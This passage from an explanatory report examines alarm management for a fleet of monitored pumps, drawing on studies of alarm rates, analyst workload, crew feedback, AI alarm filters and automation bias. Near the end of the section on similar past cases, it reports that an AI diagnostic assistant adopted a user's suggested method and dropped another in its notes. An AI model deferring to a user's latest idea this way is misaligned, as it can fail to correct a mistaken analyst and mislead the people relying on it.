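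The table gives the main targets, as compiled in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). The limit for high-priority alarms comes from VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (2016). A standing alarm here means one that has been active for more than 24 hours, which many guides call a "stale" alarm.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
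| Average number of alarms | About 1 per 10 minutes (144 a day) | More than 2 per 10 minutes (288 a day) |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | High priority over 15% |
| Standing alarms | Under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |

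An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than an operator can handle. EEMUA defines it as starting when more than 10 new alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ending when fewer than five do. VanCamp writes that poorly performing systems commonly peak above 250 alarms in 10 minutes, which is about the rate in the last minutes at Milford Haven.

A monthly average can hide these floods. In an example from VanCamp, an operator received 16.5 alarms an hour on average, not far above the recommended maximum of 12. But the rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 an hour the rest of the time. By these figures, the plant was in flood about 9% of the time, and more than half of its alarms arrived then.

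### What the targets rest on

The IChemE Safety Centre bases the average target on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. One person can therefore handle one alarm every ten minutes. Taken literally, this would leave the operator no time for anything else, and an alarm that arrived early would have to wait. One company described in exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* sets much lower limits. It considers a system normal if alarms take up 40% of an operator's time, good at 10% and excellent at 4%. With one alarm every ten minutes, the operator would have 240, 60 and 24 seconds per alarm, respectively.

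VanCamp, a member of the ISA-18.2 committee, says that the targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees and need more research. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and control system suppliers, has funded some of that research. In its first study, described in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, more than 30 students at Louisiana State University responded to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes on a pipeline simulator. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the students took about the same time to respond at the four lower rates but significantly longer at 20.

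Based on this study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* recommends no more than one alarm a minute, which agrees with the limit of 10 in any ten minutes. But the study doesn't support the much stricter average target, because the students did as well with ten alarms as with one. The runs lasted only ten minutes, so they can't show how people would cope over a whole shift. An article in *Chemical Engineering* suggests that operators can perhaps handle 10 simple alarms in ten minutes, but not for many such periods in a row.

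In the second study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, 25 experienced pipeline and refinery operators worked through six one-hour scenarios, longer than the runs in the first study, with 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms. *How many alarms can an operator handle?* points out that the professionals had fewer top-priority alarms at their highest rate than the students had faced, so the result doesn't prove that professionals can handle more alarms than students. The number of urgent alarms may matter more than the total.

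At 20 alarms in ten minutes, the students responded faster when the screen grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time. The professionals were slightly faster with the grouped display too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing unimportant alarms. Its 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group saw all the alarms, and another had a system designed to filter out non-critical ones. In two scenarios with few alarms, the groups performed about equally well. In the third, a cooling fault caused an alarm flood, and participants had to get through 18 minutes without the reactor overheating. The group with filtered alarms failed significantly less often.

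Amazu and colleagues also report longer response times for this group. In that scenario, though, response time measured how long participants kept the reactor under control, so longer was better. The evidence is still modest. Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two of these would look significant by chance. They also describe the new system as both filtering and prioritising alarms, so the experiment can't show which helped.

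### Why plants keep alarms they don't need

Rationalisation is the process of deciding which alarms a plant should have. A team that includes operators and engineers reviews each alarm and asks what the operator should do when it sounds. If there is nothing to do, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a message that needs no response. HSE also says the alarm must sound early enough for the operator to complete the response before the situation gets worse. The team then gives each remaining alarm a priority, usually based on how bad the consequences of doing nothing would be and how soon they would occur.

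Many of the alarms that fail this review are duplicates. In VanCamp's example, a pump shuts down and sets off three alarms, for the pump failure, the low flow and the low pressure, when the operator needs only one. Strobhar estimates that 40% to 50% of alarms on units that have never gone through rationalisation either duplicate another alarm or require no action.

A full review takes a lot of work, so plants with fairly good systems often start with the most frequent alarms. VanCamp describes a common pattern in which ten sources out of many thousands produce about 80% of a plant's alarms. One of these sources may sound so often simply because of a loose cable or a badly chosen deadband. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests testing proposed changes on the past month's or year's alarms to see how much they would have helped.

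Many plants still have far too many alarms, more than 25 years after EEMUA's first guide. Strobhar mainly blames fear. Operators worry that they will one day need an alarm they removed, and one told him "I feel better having it" about an alarm with no known use. Engineers worry about being blamed for understating a danger. They may assign a high priority to a rising liquid level because it could eventually wreck a compressor and start a fire, even though the compressor would shut itself down long before that. If every alarm gets a high priority, the priorities no longer help operators decide what to do first.

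Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, examined three months of alarm records from working plant and found that high-priority alarms made up 25% to 30% of the total, five to six times the recommended share. Guy estimated that suppressing selected alarms could cut the alarm rate by up to 30%.

Strobhar says that none of the alarm-related incidents he has examined happened because an alarm was missing. His consultancy helps plants improve their alarm systems, so he has an interest in the argument. It is still plausible for a control room, where operators can also see the process on their screens, but less convincing for a fleet. The pump analysts have no other regular source of information about most machines, so if the company removes the only alarm for a certain fault, nobody may find out about the fault until the pump breaks down. Before removing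 an alarm, the company should check past repairs to see whether another alarm would have caught the same faults.

Keeping every alarm is also risky, because staff may switch them all off. Both the day and night drillers had switched off all their alarms before a blowout and fire at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma in 2018, according to IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024). The crew missed signs that gas was entering the well. The alarm system did not distinguish properly between drilling and other phases of work, so it would have produced many non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout. US investigators concluded that it would not have effectively warned the driller even if it had been on.

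### Counting minutes instead of alarms

The pump company's loose threshold produces 59 alarms a day, well below the 144 recommended for a single control room operator. But a control room operator can often respond to an alarm by adjusting a valve, while a pump analyst may have to compare vibration trends, read maintenance records and call the site. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that other industries need to adjust the control room targets to their own work.

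If each alarm takes 20 minutes, the loose threshold's 59 alarms need almost 20 hours of work a day. The tight threshold's 12 need four hours. The number of analysts required is:

analysts = (alarms per day × minutes per alarm) / minutes each analyst has for alarms

Suppose an analyst can spend six hours (360 minutes) of an eight-hour shift on alarms. The loose threshold then requires 3.3 analysts, or four in practice, and the tight threshold requires one. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how many analysts the company employs. The next table uses the earlier figures: a true alarm saves 20,000 and a wasted inspection costs 500. It assumes that analysts check alarms in no particular order and follow up every alarm they get to.

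| Analysts on duty | Alarms they can check | Daily value, loose threshold | Daily value, tight threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 47,000 | 137,500 |
| 2 | 36 | 95,000 | 137,500 |
| 3 | 54 | 142,000 | 137,500 |
| 4 | 72 | 155,000 | 137,500 |

With one or two analysts, the tight threshold is much better, because the loose one produces so many alarms that most of the true ones are never checked. With four, the loose threshold is worth 17,500 a day more, so the company should choose it if the three additional analysts cost less than that.

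Sorting alarms from highest score to lowest lets a company with a small team keep the loose threshold without losing the benefits of the tight one, as long as analysts follow the order and nobody expects them to finish the list. A single analyst will start with the same 12 alarms that the tight threshold would have raised, then use the remaining two hours for the next six.

The 20 minutes is an average, and true alarms may take longer than false ones. If a true alarm takes an hour and a false one takes ten minutes, analysts need about 17 hours a day to handle the alarms at the loose threshold and almost eight at the tight one. The tight threshold produces a fifth as many alarms but saves just over half the work. A company should time its analysts on both kinds of alarm before deciding how many to hire.

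The number of alarms would also vary from day to day. On about 19 days in 20, the loose threshold would produce between 45 and 73 alarms, so four analysts could almost always finish the list. Three analysts would fall behind by an average of five alarms a day and have about 100 unopened alarms after 20 working days.

Larger teams can waste time if everyone checks every alarm. exida gives the example of a control room where three operators share one alarm horn, so each has to check whether a new alarm is theirs. If four pump analysts each spent a minute on each of the 59 alarms before deciding who should take it, they would spend nearly four hours a day between them. Software that assigns each alarm to one person would avoid most of this.

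If the analysts confirm nine new faults a day and repairs take ten days to arrange, about 90 pumps will be waiting for repair at any time, with their alarms still standing. Rechecking them all would take 30 hours a day. VanCamp considers it a mistake to use an alarm list to track outstanding maintenance. The company should move confirmed faults to a repair list and raise a new alarm only if the pump gets worse.

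### When 300 alarms arrive in an hour

In the earlier example, a faulty sensor update reaches 1,000 pumps and adds about 300 false alarms. If they all arrive within an hour, four analysts would each receive 12 or 13 every ten minutes, only slightly above the control room definition of a flood. But at 20 minutes each, checking the alarms would take 100 hours. The team would need more than four days if it did nothing else, and more than three weeks if it also kept up with the usual alarms. By then, the model would have flagged many of the same pumps again.

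A control room's flood limit is therefore a poor sign of whether a monitoring centre is overloaded. It can also be too strict. A model that scores the fleet once a day may deliver all 59 alarms at six in the morning, which counts as a flood even if four analysts can finish them by the afternoon. The company should instead compare how long alarms wait with how quickly the faults develop.

Grouping alarms is the best first response to the sensor problem. If the software shows that 300 pumps with the same sensor version all set off alarms within an hour of an update, an analyst can investigate them as one problem, which might take one hour instead of 100.

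Suppressing the whole group would probably hide two pumps with real faults. If the update raised every pump's score by about the same amount, the software can subtract that amount and apply the threshold again. Under the bell curves used earlier, this would reduce the group from about 300 alarms to 12, including the two real faults, and the analysts could check all 12 in four hours. If the error varies from pump to pump, the correction will work less well, and the company may have to rely on other sensors or site inspections until an engineer fixes the update.

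Grouping can also hide a real fault that many pumps share. If a bad batch of seals damages 100 pumps, the alarms may look much like those from a sensor error, and an analyst who has just dealt with the update may dismiss them as more of the same error. Crews could quickly tell which it is by inspecting ten of the pumps, since most would have a fault if the seals were bad and probably none would if the sensors were wrong. But inspecting a random ten of the 300 pumps with sensor errors would have only about a 7% chance of finding at least one of the two faulty pumps among them.

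Process plants also use preset rules to suppress alarms. A common rule turns off low-flow alarms when an operator has deliberately stopped the pump. This works well if the system's reading of the pump's state is correct, but at Milford Haven the control system showed a closed valve as open. A rule that relied on that signal could have silenced the wrong alarms. Operators can also "shelve", or temporarily hide, an alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre's definition of shelving includes a control, such as a time limit after which the alarm returns.

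Time limits matter even more in a fleet because one rule can silence many machines. If the company suppresses all alarms from the 1,000 updated pumps and nobody removes the rule after the repair, about two new faults a day will develop in those pumps without an alarm. The rest of the fleet will still produce its usual 47 alarms a day, so the analysts will have little reason to notice the missing ones.

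## Checking an alarm and getting the site crew to act

Even if the company has enough analysts to check all 59 alarms a day, a faulty pump won't be repaired until somebody on site agrees to stop it or open it up. The site crew has other work waiting and often can't see the data behind the alarm, and the analyst can't inspect the pump from the monitoring centre. If analysts pass on 80% of the true alarms and crews act on 80% of what they receive, only 64% of the true alarms lead to a repair. At the loose threshold, the company would then repair fewer than six of the nine faulty pumps the model would catch.

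Maintenance decision-makers seem to refuse advice from prediction software often. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* (Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier research has repeatedly found such refusals. The analyst also has to know whom to convince. PrimaVera (2025), a Dutch research project on predictive maintenance, describes interviews at a private company where only planners made the maintenance decisions and a public one where technicians could make them too.

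### One alarm on the railway

Technicians in Britain's rail maintenance control rooms do much the same job as the pump analysts. They watch data from signals and points (the movable rails that switch a train from one track to another) and send teams to the trackside. For *Modelling decision-making within rail maintenance control rooms*, Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2020) asked six technicians in three control rooms to talk through recent faults they had found challenging.

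In one case, a signaller in the same room as the technician reported that the system could no longer detect the position of a set of points. The technician concluded that the fault was genuine because manual control of the points didn't work either. The technician then looked at the voltage and current, considered the weather and recalled similar faults at the same place. That was enough to send out a team with a fair idea of what was wrong.

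In their notes on this case, the researchers ask whether the team ever heard that idea. If it didn't, the team had to start the diagnosis again and couldn't tell a well-supported alarm from a guess.

If the control room acts on a false alarm, it may slow or stop trains unnecessarily, and someone has to pay fines for the delay. If nobody acts on a genuine fault, the points can seriously disrupt the service. Afterwards, a logbook records the fault as fixed, active, unknown or cleared on its own, along with the usual cause and remedy. A technician can learn little about whether the alarm was right from a fault marked unknown or cleared on its own.

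False alarms were among the types of case technicians most often chose as challenging. In two of the control rooms, they used their knowledge of the location and the equipment's history to judge whether an alarm was genuine. In the third, a national centre with much more monitoring equipment, they trusted the system more. Dadashi and colleagues suggest this may be because staff there had maintained the equipment more regularly and updated the alarm thresholds recently. The study included two technicians per room, too few to rule out other reasons.

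### Who pays for a wasted visit

The analyst and the crew can disagree about an alarm even if both reason correctly. Under the earlier cost rule, an inspection was worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 2.4%, because a wasted inspection cost 500 and a true alarm saved 20,000. Suppose a crew has to stop production to open a pump, so a wasted inspection costs 8,000. The cut-off then rises to 8,000 / 28,000, or 29%. An alarm with a 15% chance of being true justifies a quick look but not a stoppage. The disagreement will be worse if the site pays for the stoppage and the monitoring centre pays nothing for its false alarms.

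A cheap check between the alarm and the decision to stop production can solve much of this problem. Suppose a crew member takes a handheld vibration reading while the pump is running, and this reading detects 90% of faults but wrongly indicates a fault in 10% of healthy pumps. Of the 59 pumps with alarms, it would flag about eight faulty pumps and five healthy ones. Each of those 13 pumps has a 62% chance of being faulty, well above the 29% needed to justify stopping production. About one of the other 46 would be faulty, a 2% chance for each, so the crew can leave them running while the analyst monitors them.

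These figures assume that errors in the handheld reading are unrelated to errors in the model. This is fairly realistic for alarms caused by a bad cable or sensor, because the handheld instrument uses neither. An analyst learns much less from looking at the same faulty signal again. The crew may also know about things that never reach the database. Löwenmark and colleagues mention that a knock to a cable, or a strongly magnetic object near a sensor, can produce a signal that looks like a fault when there is no lasting problem. Someone who was working next to the machine at the time could quickly explain such an alarm.

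### How truck technicians used AI alarms

The most detailed field evidence on how people act on a fleet's alarms comes from trucks. In *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, Harris and Yellen (2024) studied about 700 heavy trucks at a US consumer goods company that in March 2020 began using an AI tool to predict engine breakdowns. Each technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks, sees their data and decides on repairs, so one person does the work of both analyst and crew.

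The tool calculates its alarms from sensor readings and fault codes that technicians could already see, but a truck produces about 4,000 readings a day, far too many for anyone to follow. High-severity alarms came before 21.4% of breakdowns and also appeared in 2.3% of truck-weeks without one. Breakdowns occurred in about 1.5% of truck-weeks, so roughly one high-severity alarm in eight preceded a breakdown. The alarms were probably more accurate than this, because a repair can prevent the breakdown that an alarm predicted.

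Technicians repaired the engine in 36.6% of the weeks with a high-severity alarm, compared with 10.5% of all weeks. The alarms don't explain the whole difference, because technicians already responded to the same patterns in the data before they had the tool. Harris and Yellen estimate that the alarms themselves raised the chance of a repair in the same week by 18 percentage points.

Nearly two thirds of these alarms therefore led to no repair in the same week. Technicians may have overlooked them or had good reasons to wait, such as a shortage of parts. To distinguish these cases, Harris and Yellen built a model of a technician who repairs a truck when the perceived risk of a breakdown exceeds the ratio of repair cost to breakdown cost. The simulated technicians made the wrong decision in 4.3% of truck-weeks without the tool and 1.5% with it, a reduction that saved $240 to $480 per truck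 per year.

The raw records show no such saving. Neither repairs nor breakdowns changed significantly after the tool arrived, probably because the pandemic made repairs more expensive at about the same time. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model separates the tool's effect from the pandemic's.

In the simulation, all the saving comes from avoiding needless repairs. Repair costs fall by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rise by about $60. Technicians apparently treated the absence of an alarm as a reason to leave a truck alone. Harris and Yellen add that the absence of an alarm might protect a technician from criticism if the truck then broke down. Yet the absence of a high-severity alarm lowered the risk of a breakdown that week only from 1.5% to about 1.2%.

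### Showing how likely and how urgent a fault is

If every alarm looks the same, analysts can't see the large differences between pumps. Of the 59 alarms at the loose threshold, 12 would also exceed the tight one, and 7 of those 12 are true, compared with only 2 of the other 47. Suppose the software labels the 12 as "58% likely" and the 47 as "4% likely", and analysts answer 58% of the first group and 4% of the second. The alarms would then be worth about 81,000 a day, compared with 24,000 without the labels. If analysts had time to answer every alarm, they would still get the full 155,000, compared with at most 137,500 at the tight threshold.

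This assumes that analysts judge each group by its own record. In the experiments with several automated aids, people's distrust of one aid tended to affect how they treated the others.

The truck technicians responded more to high-severity alarms, which raised the chance of a repair by 18 percentage points, compared with about 5 for medium-severity ones. But the company's managers had assigned severity by type of fault, rating engine overheating as high and a coolant leak as medium. The medium-severity alarms were also worse at predicting breakdowns. The technicians could have been responding to the label, the danger or what they had learned about the alarms' accuracy.

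Likelihood and urgency need separate labels. A bearing that almost certainly has a fault may be able to run for another six months, while a seal with a 20% chance of leaking may need a visit today. Network Rail's *National Operating Procedure (NOP) 3.22* (2017), which applies to Britain's main rail network, calls a signal from monitoring equipment an "alarm" if it may require emergency access to the track and an "alert" if it can wait for normal planning. From the label, the track team can tell when to go, which is what they most need to know, but not how likely they are to find a fault.

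Uncertainty labels can also mislead if their designer ignores the consequences of a mistake. The security system that Chowdhury and Tanvir propose shows analysts a corrected probability, a recommendation and an uncertainty label. It labels probabilities between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain, and those below 35% or above 65% as having low uncertainty. But the system recommends investigating anything above 9%, so an alarm at 10% gets the "low uncertainty" label even though it is very close to the point where the recommendation changes. The system also has a safety rule that forwards highly uncertain alarms even when they fall below the cut-off. With these numbers the rule never takes effect, because every highly uncertain alarm is already far above 9%.

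### Raw data, explanations and similar cases

Access to the raw data is more useful for checking an alarm than for finding a fault in the first place. Before the truck technicians had the tool, they were poor at predicting which trucks would break down, with an estimated AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. With the tool, their AUROC rose to 0.70. A model that Harris and Yellen trained on the same data reached 0.78, so the data contained more information than people could extract by themselves.

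Once an alarm has directed an operator to one place, separate displays can help confirm it. For *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016) watched six operators in a London control room that manages the railway's electricity supply. The room's screens duplicate a lot of information, which operators use to confirm failures. If a circuit breaker fails, for example, they can compare the displays for alternating and direct current to see how far the fault extends.

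An explanation can help people find errors in a model's alarms or just make them accept more alarms. Many evaluations don't distinguish these effects. Suppose analysts follow up 60% of true pump alarms and 60% of false ones, and the company tests two kinds of explanation.

| | True alarms followed up | False alarms followed up | Share of all alarms followed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.4 of 9 | 30 of 50 | 60% |
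| Persuasive explanation | 7.2 of 9 | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 7.2 of 9 | 15 of 50 | 38% |

Both explanations lead to the same number of repairs, but the persuasive one also leads to 25 more wasted inspections a day. A company that measured only acceptance would choose the persuasive one. Some of PrimaVera's planned experiments will test system features that may make people more willing to accept advice. For those features, the company would also need to know what happens when the advice is wrong. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite earlier work in which people overtrusted models that seemed easy to interpret, even when the predictions were unreliable.

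A common way to explain an alarm is to list the sensors that contributed most to its score, but this may not expose many errors. A worn bearing and a loose cable can both produce abnormal vibration readings, so the list could look the same for both. A more useful explanation would show that the vibration has risen steadily at a frequency typical of bearing damage, that the temperature has also risen, and that nobody has touched the sensor for a month. The analyst can check each of these points and could find that one is wrong.

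Analysts can also check similar past cases as evidence. Löwenmark and colleagues built an AI assistant for a paper machine, using vibration recordings and analysts' notes on them. When a new recording arrives, the software finds the five most similar recordings from other parts of the machine. A language model then uses the notes attached to those recordings to diagnose what is wrong and determine whether to raise an alarm.

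An analyst should look at more than the closest match, because it can point to different faults from one day to the next. In one example, an analyst had noted early signs of bearing damage on a roller. The closest match to a recording made 16 days later came from a part that was about to get a new sensor, which would suggest a sensor fault. The closest match to the following day's recording came from a drying cylinder that was about to get a new bearing, which would suggest a bearing fault.

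Löwenmark and colleagues tested the assistant on 130 cases in which an analyst had written a note. It identified the problem correctly in 71% of them, counting as correct 20 answers that were only partly right because they named more than one fault. When the assistant raised an alarm before its data ran out, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 67% when the data ran out and it had to give an answer. With so few cases, that gap could easily be due to chance.

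Another AI agent did most of the marking by comparing each answer with the analyst's note. A human analyst helped check the first ten. In two of them, the agent had marked the assistant wrong for finding no serious fault before a part was replaced. The analyst sided with the assistant because the replacement had been planned and had nothing to do with the part's condition.

In a second test, the assistant looked at data from 20 parts in the weeks after a repair, when most of them should have been healthy. It raised one false alarm and one redundant one. Löwenmark and colleagues call a 5% false-alarm rate much better than existing systems, in which fewer than 20% of alarms are informative. But the two figures can't be compared directly, because the 5% is a share of mostly healthy parts and the 20% is a share of alarms. If 5% of 5,000 healthy pumps each produced one false alarm over a similar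 period of about 17 days, the analysts would get roughly 250 false alarms, or 15 a day. One false alarm in 20 cases is too little evidence to estimate the rate well, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from fewer than 10 to more than 1,200.

The analyst who helped with the evaluation thought the assistant would be a valuable addition, especially when it justified its diagnosis with trends from each measuring point. This suggests that analysts may accept the assistant, but the study didn't measure whether these justifications helped them notice wrong diagnoses. In one conversation, a user suggested a way to detect sensor faults, and the assistant used only that method, although its notes contained another. An assistant that follows the user's latest suggestion so readily may not correct an analyst who is mistaken.

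### Recording what the crew found

The crew usually has the best evidence about whether an alarm was true, because it sees the worn bearing or the loose cable. If nobody records what the crew finds, the analyst doesn't learn which alarms to trust and the company can't improve the model. Siemens reports that site crews found 98% of work orders correct, which shows that such feedback is possible in a large wind fleet, though the figure is the company's own.

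Incomplete records can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose crews inspect all 59 pumps and write a report on seven of the nine faults they find, but on only 10 of the 50 visits that find nothing. The records would show seven faults in 17 inspections, a predictive value of 41%, when the real figure is 15%. Crews have much more reason to write up a repair, which uses parts and time, than to describe a healthy pump.

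The crew also has to record what it found, not just what it did. "Roller replaced" could mean that the roller was badly worn or that its replacement was due. The truck data have a related problem, since an alarm that led to a successful repair looks the same as a false alarm: no breakdown follows either one. A short form with four choices would prevent most of this confusion: machine fault, sensor or cable fault, no fault found, or not inspected. The crew could add a photograph of the part it removed. The form should go back to the analyst who passed on the alarm and to the people who maintain the model.

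An alarm system can fail if it asks operators for too much feedback. Arundo's *Equipment Monitoring and Alarm Fatigue in the Age of AI* describes an industrial company whose new software raised an alarm for every unusual event and asked operators to label each one, so that it could learn which events mattered. The operators couldn't keep up. The company considered setting up a full-time centre to handle the alarms, and eventually removed the software. The equipment rarely failed anyway, and already had fixed-limit alarms and monitoring by its manufacturers. Arundo sells industrial software and doesn't name the company, so this is only an anecdote. Still, it supports asking for a label only when somebody has already inspected the machine for another reason, and in a small sample of other cases.

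Löwenmark and colleagues point out that a machine without notes isn't necessarily healthy, because analysts may leave early bearing damage unrecorded. Software that treats every machine without notes as healthy will learn to ignore early damage.

### Putting another AI in front of the analyst

Some developers want a second AI system to check the model's alarms and remove the false ones before an analyst sees them. Suppose this filter removes 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones at the loose threshold. The table uses the same costs as before.

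| | Loose threshold | Loose threshold with filter | Tight threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms per day | 9 | 8.6 | 7 |
| False alarms per day | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Predictive value | 15% | 46% | 58% |
| Daily value if people act on every alarm | 155,000 | 166,000 | 137,500 |
| Daily value if they answer only the share that is true | 24,000 | 77,000 | 80,000 |

At 20 minutes per alarm, checking the filtered list takes just over six hours, so one analyst could almost finish it. Checking the unfiltered list would take more than three analysts.

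The filter in this example is better than a higher threshold. Under the bell curves used earlier, a threshold that let through only 10 false alarms would catch about 7.6 faulty pumps, compared with the filter's 8.6. To catch the extra one, the filter has to use information the model doesn't have, such as maintenance records, or make better use of the same data. A filter that only rechecks the model's score can't do this.

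How many true alarms the filter can lose and still be worth using depends on what would happen without it. If crews would otherwise inspect all 59 pumps, removing 40 false alarms saves 20,000 a day, the value of one true alarm, so the filter is worthwhile only if it loses fewer than one true alarm in nine. If a single analyst would otherwise check 18 alarms in no particular order, the filter could lose about two thirds of the true alarms and still be an improvement. But if it lost more than about a fifth, the company would do better with the tight threshold and no filter.

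It also matters which true alarms the filter removes. If it removed a random 5% of them each day, an analyst would soon see an alarm from a faulty pump that set one off daily, but if it removed every alarm for a certain kind of seal leak, no analyst would ever see the alarms for that fault.

Tests that contain only false alarms can't show whether a filter also removes true ones. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a filter for alarms from patients whom Britain's National Health Service monitors at home. Software agents specialise in different causes of false alarms, such as a loose probe, movement or a chronic lung disease, and another agent combines their conclusions. The filter removed 82 of 98 simulated false alarms (83.7%), but one that removed every alarm would have scored 100%, and none of the three measures reported covers true alarms.

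The errors in this simulation were at least on the safe side. The filter did worst on false alarms where its agents disagreed, forwarding 9 of 30, and it forwarded all three in which a probe problem overlapped with the patient's illness. An analyst would probably want to see those cases. The rules that always work on false alarms are riskier. For example, the filter accepts an oxygen level of 86% or more in a patient with chronic lung disease, but investigates anything below 94% in other patients. Such a rule prevents many false alarms, but it could hide a fall from 92% to 87% in a patient who is getting worse. Misro and colleagues present the work as a test of the design and plan another with 200 real cases.

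A test needs a fair number of true alarms to be informative. If a filter kept all 60 true alarms in a test, the company could be about 95% confident that the filter loses no more than 5% of true alarms overall. If the test had only 10 and the filter kept them all, the real loss could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

A filter can also remove the wrong alarms when its probability estimates are right. For the pumps, it should compare each alarm's probability of being true with the 2.4% cut-off. Removing every alarm that is probably false would discard the 47 alarms between the two thresholds, which are worth answering even though only 4% of them are true. Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation in effect tested an automatic filter, because the software's recommendations became the decisions. In that simulation, a cut-off that ignored costs missed many more attacks.

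The company could use the second AI to sort the alarms without removing any. *Alarm Management Strategies on Ships Bridges and Railway Control Rooms* argues that helping operators prioritise alarms may be more realistic than filtering them out, because an alarm that is minor in one operating state can be critical in another. Löwenmark and colleagues also suggest that their assistant could rank alarms by how critical they are, or discard repeat alarms for faults that analysts already know about, though they want more testing first. If the 40 or so doubtful alarms go to the bottom of the list, analysts can still open them when they have time.

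If the company does remove these alarms, it should keep a record of them and have analysts check a few each day, because people who trust the filter have little other reason to look for true alarms it removed. In the example, only about one removed alarm in 90 is true, so an analyst who checked 10 a day would find a true one roughly every nine days. If a software change caused the filter to remove half of the true alarms, the analyst would find about one a day.

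## Guarding against too much trust in the model

When a good filter leaves analysts with a short list of mostly true alarms, they have less reason to check those alarms or to look for faults that aren't on the list. If the pump company improved its system until 95% of alarms were true, an analyst who handled three a day would meet a false one about once every seven working days. The analyst could easily start passing alarms on unread, much as the students in Manzey and colleagues' study often skipped the check when most of their alarms were true.

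### Errors of omission and commission

An error of omission is a failure to act on a problem because the automated system raised no alarm. For example, a pump analyst might overlook a leaking seal because the model did not flag it. An error of commission is following a wrong alarm or wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. The analyst would make this error by responding to an alarm by sending a crew to a healthy pump when the vibration trend clearly points to a loose cable.

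Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested how a computer aid affected the errors of 80 students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had the aid, which was right 94% of the time. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

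Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than it requires. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer, manage fuel and watch for engine faults in a flight simulator. Automation dealt with most of the engine faults, and the participants had to catch the rest. They caught 33% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. When they had nothing to do except watch the engine, they caught nearly all of the faults it missed.

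Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought the two lines of research together. They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that attention also plays a large part in automation bias. People may not look at evidence besides the automation's output, or may look at it without taking it in. At a monitoring centre, checking 59 alarms competes for an analyst's attention with watching the pumps without alarms.

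### What experience, training and accountability change

Professionals can also trust automation too much. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 airline pilots in a simulator missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. Every pilot who responded to a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

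Experience can reduce the errors people make when they trust a model too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did about as well when the suggestion was right, but still rated 46% correctly when it was wrong.

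Training has worked better against errors of commission (following wrong advice) than errors of omission (missing problems the system didn't flag). In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues taught some students about automation bias before a flight task. These students made fewer errors of commission but just as many errors of omission. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. A likely reason training didn't reduce omissions is that advice on the screen can remind people of the warning about bias, but nothing reminds them when the system is silent.

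Letting people see the system fail reduces excessive trust more than telling them that it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 participants on a simulated process plant and let some of them see a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than participants who had only been told that it might be wrong, though still not always thoroughly enough.

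The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as response speed, did not reduce errors in this way. An attempt to make the airline pilots accountable had no clear effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Judging analysts at a monitoring centre on how quickly they clear alarms is therefore unlikely to make them check more carefully.

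### When not checking is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to much of this research in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, and should look less often at those that rarely go wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Otherwise, "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

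At the loose threshold, one of the 4,941 silent pumps has a fault, and finding it saves 20,000. Looking at one silent pump is therefore worth an average of 20,000 / 4,941, or about 4. If an analyst's time costs 60 an hour, looking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about four minutes per pump. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, using the earlier savings for pumps with a spare and pumps that can stop production.

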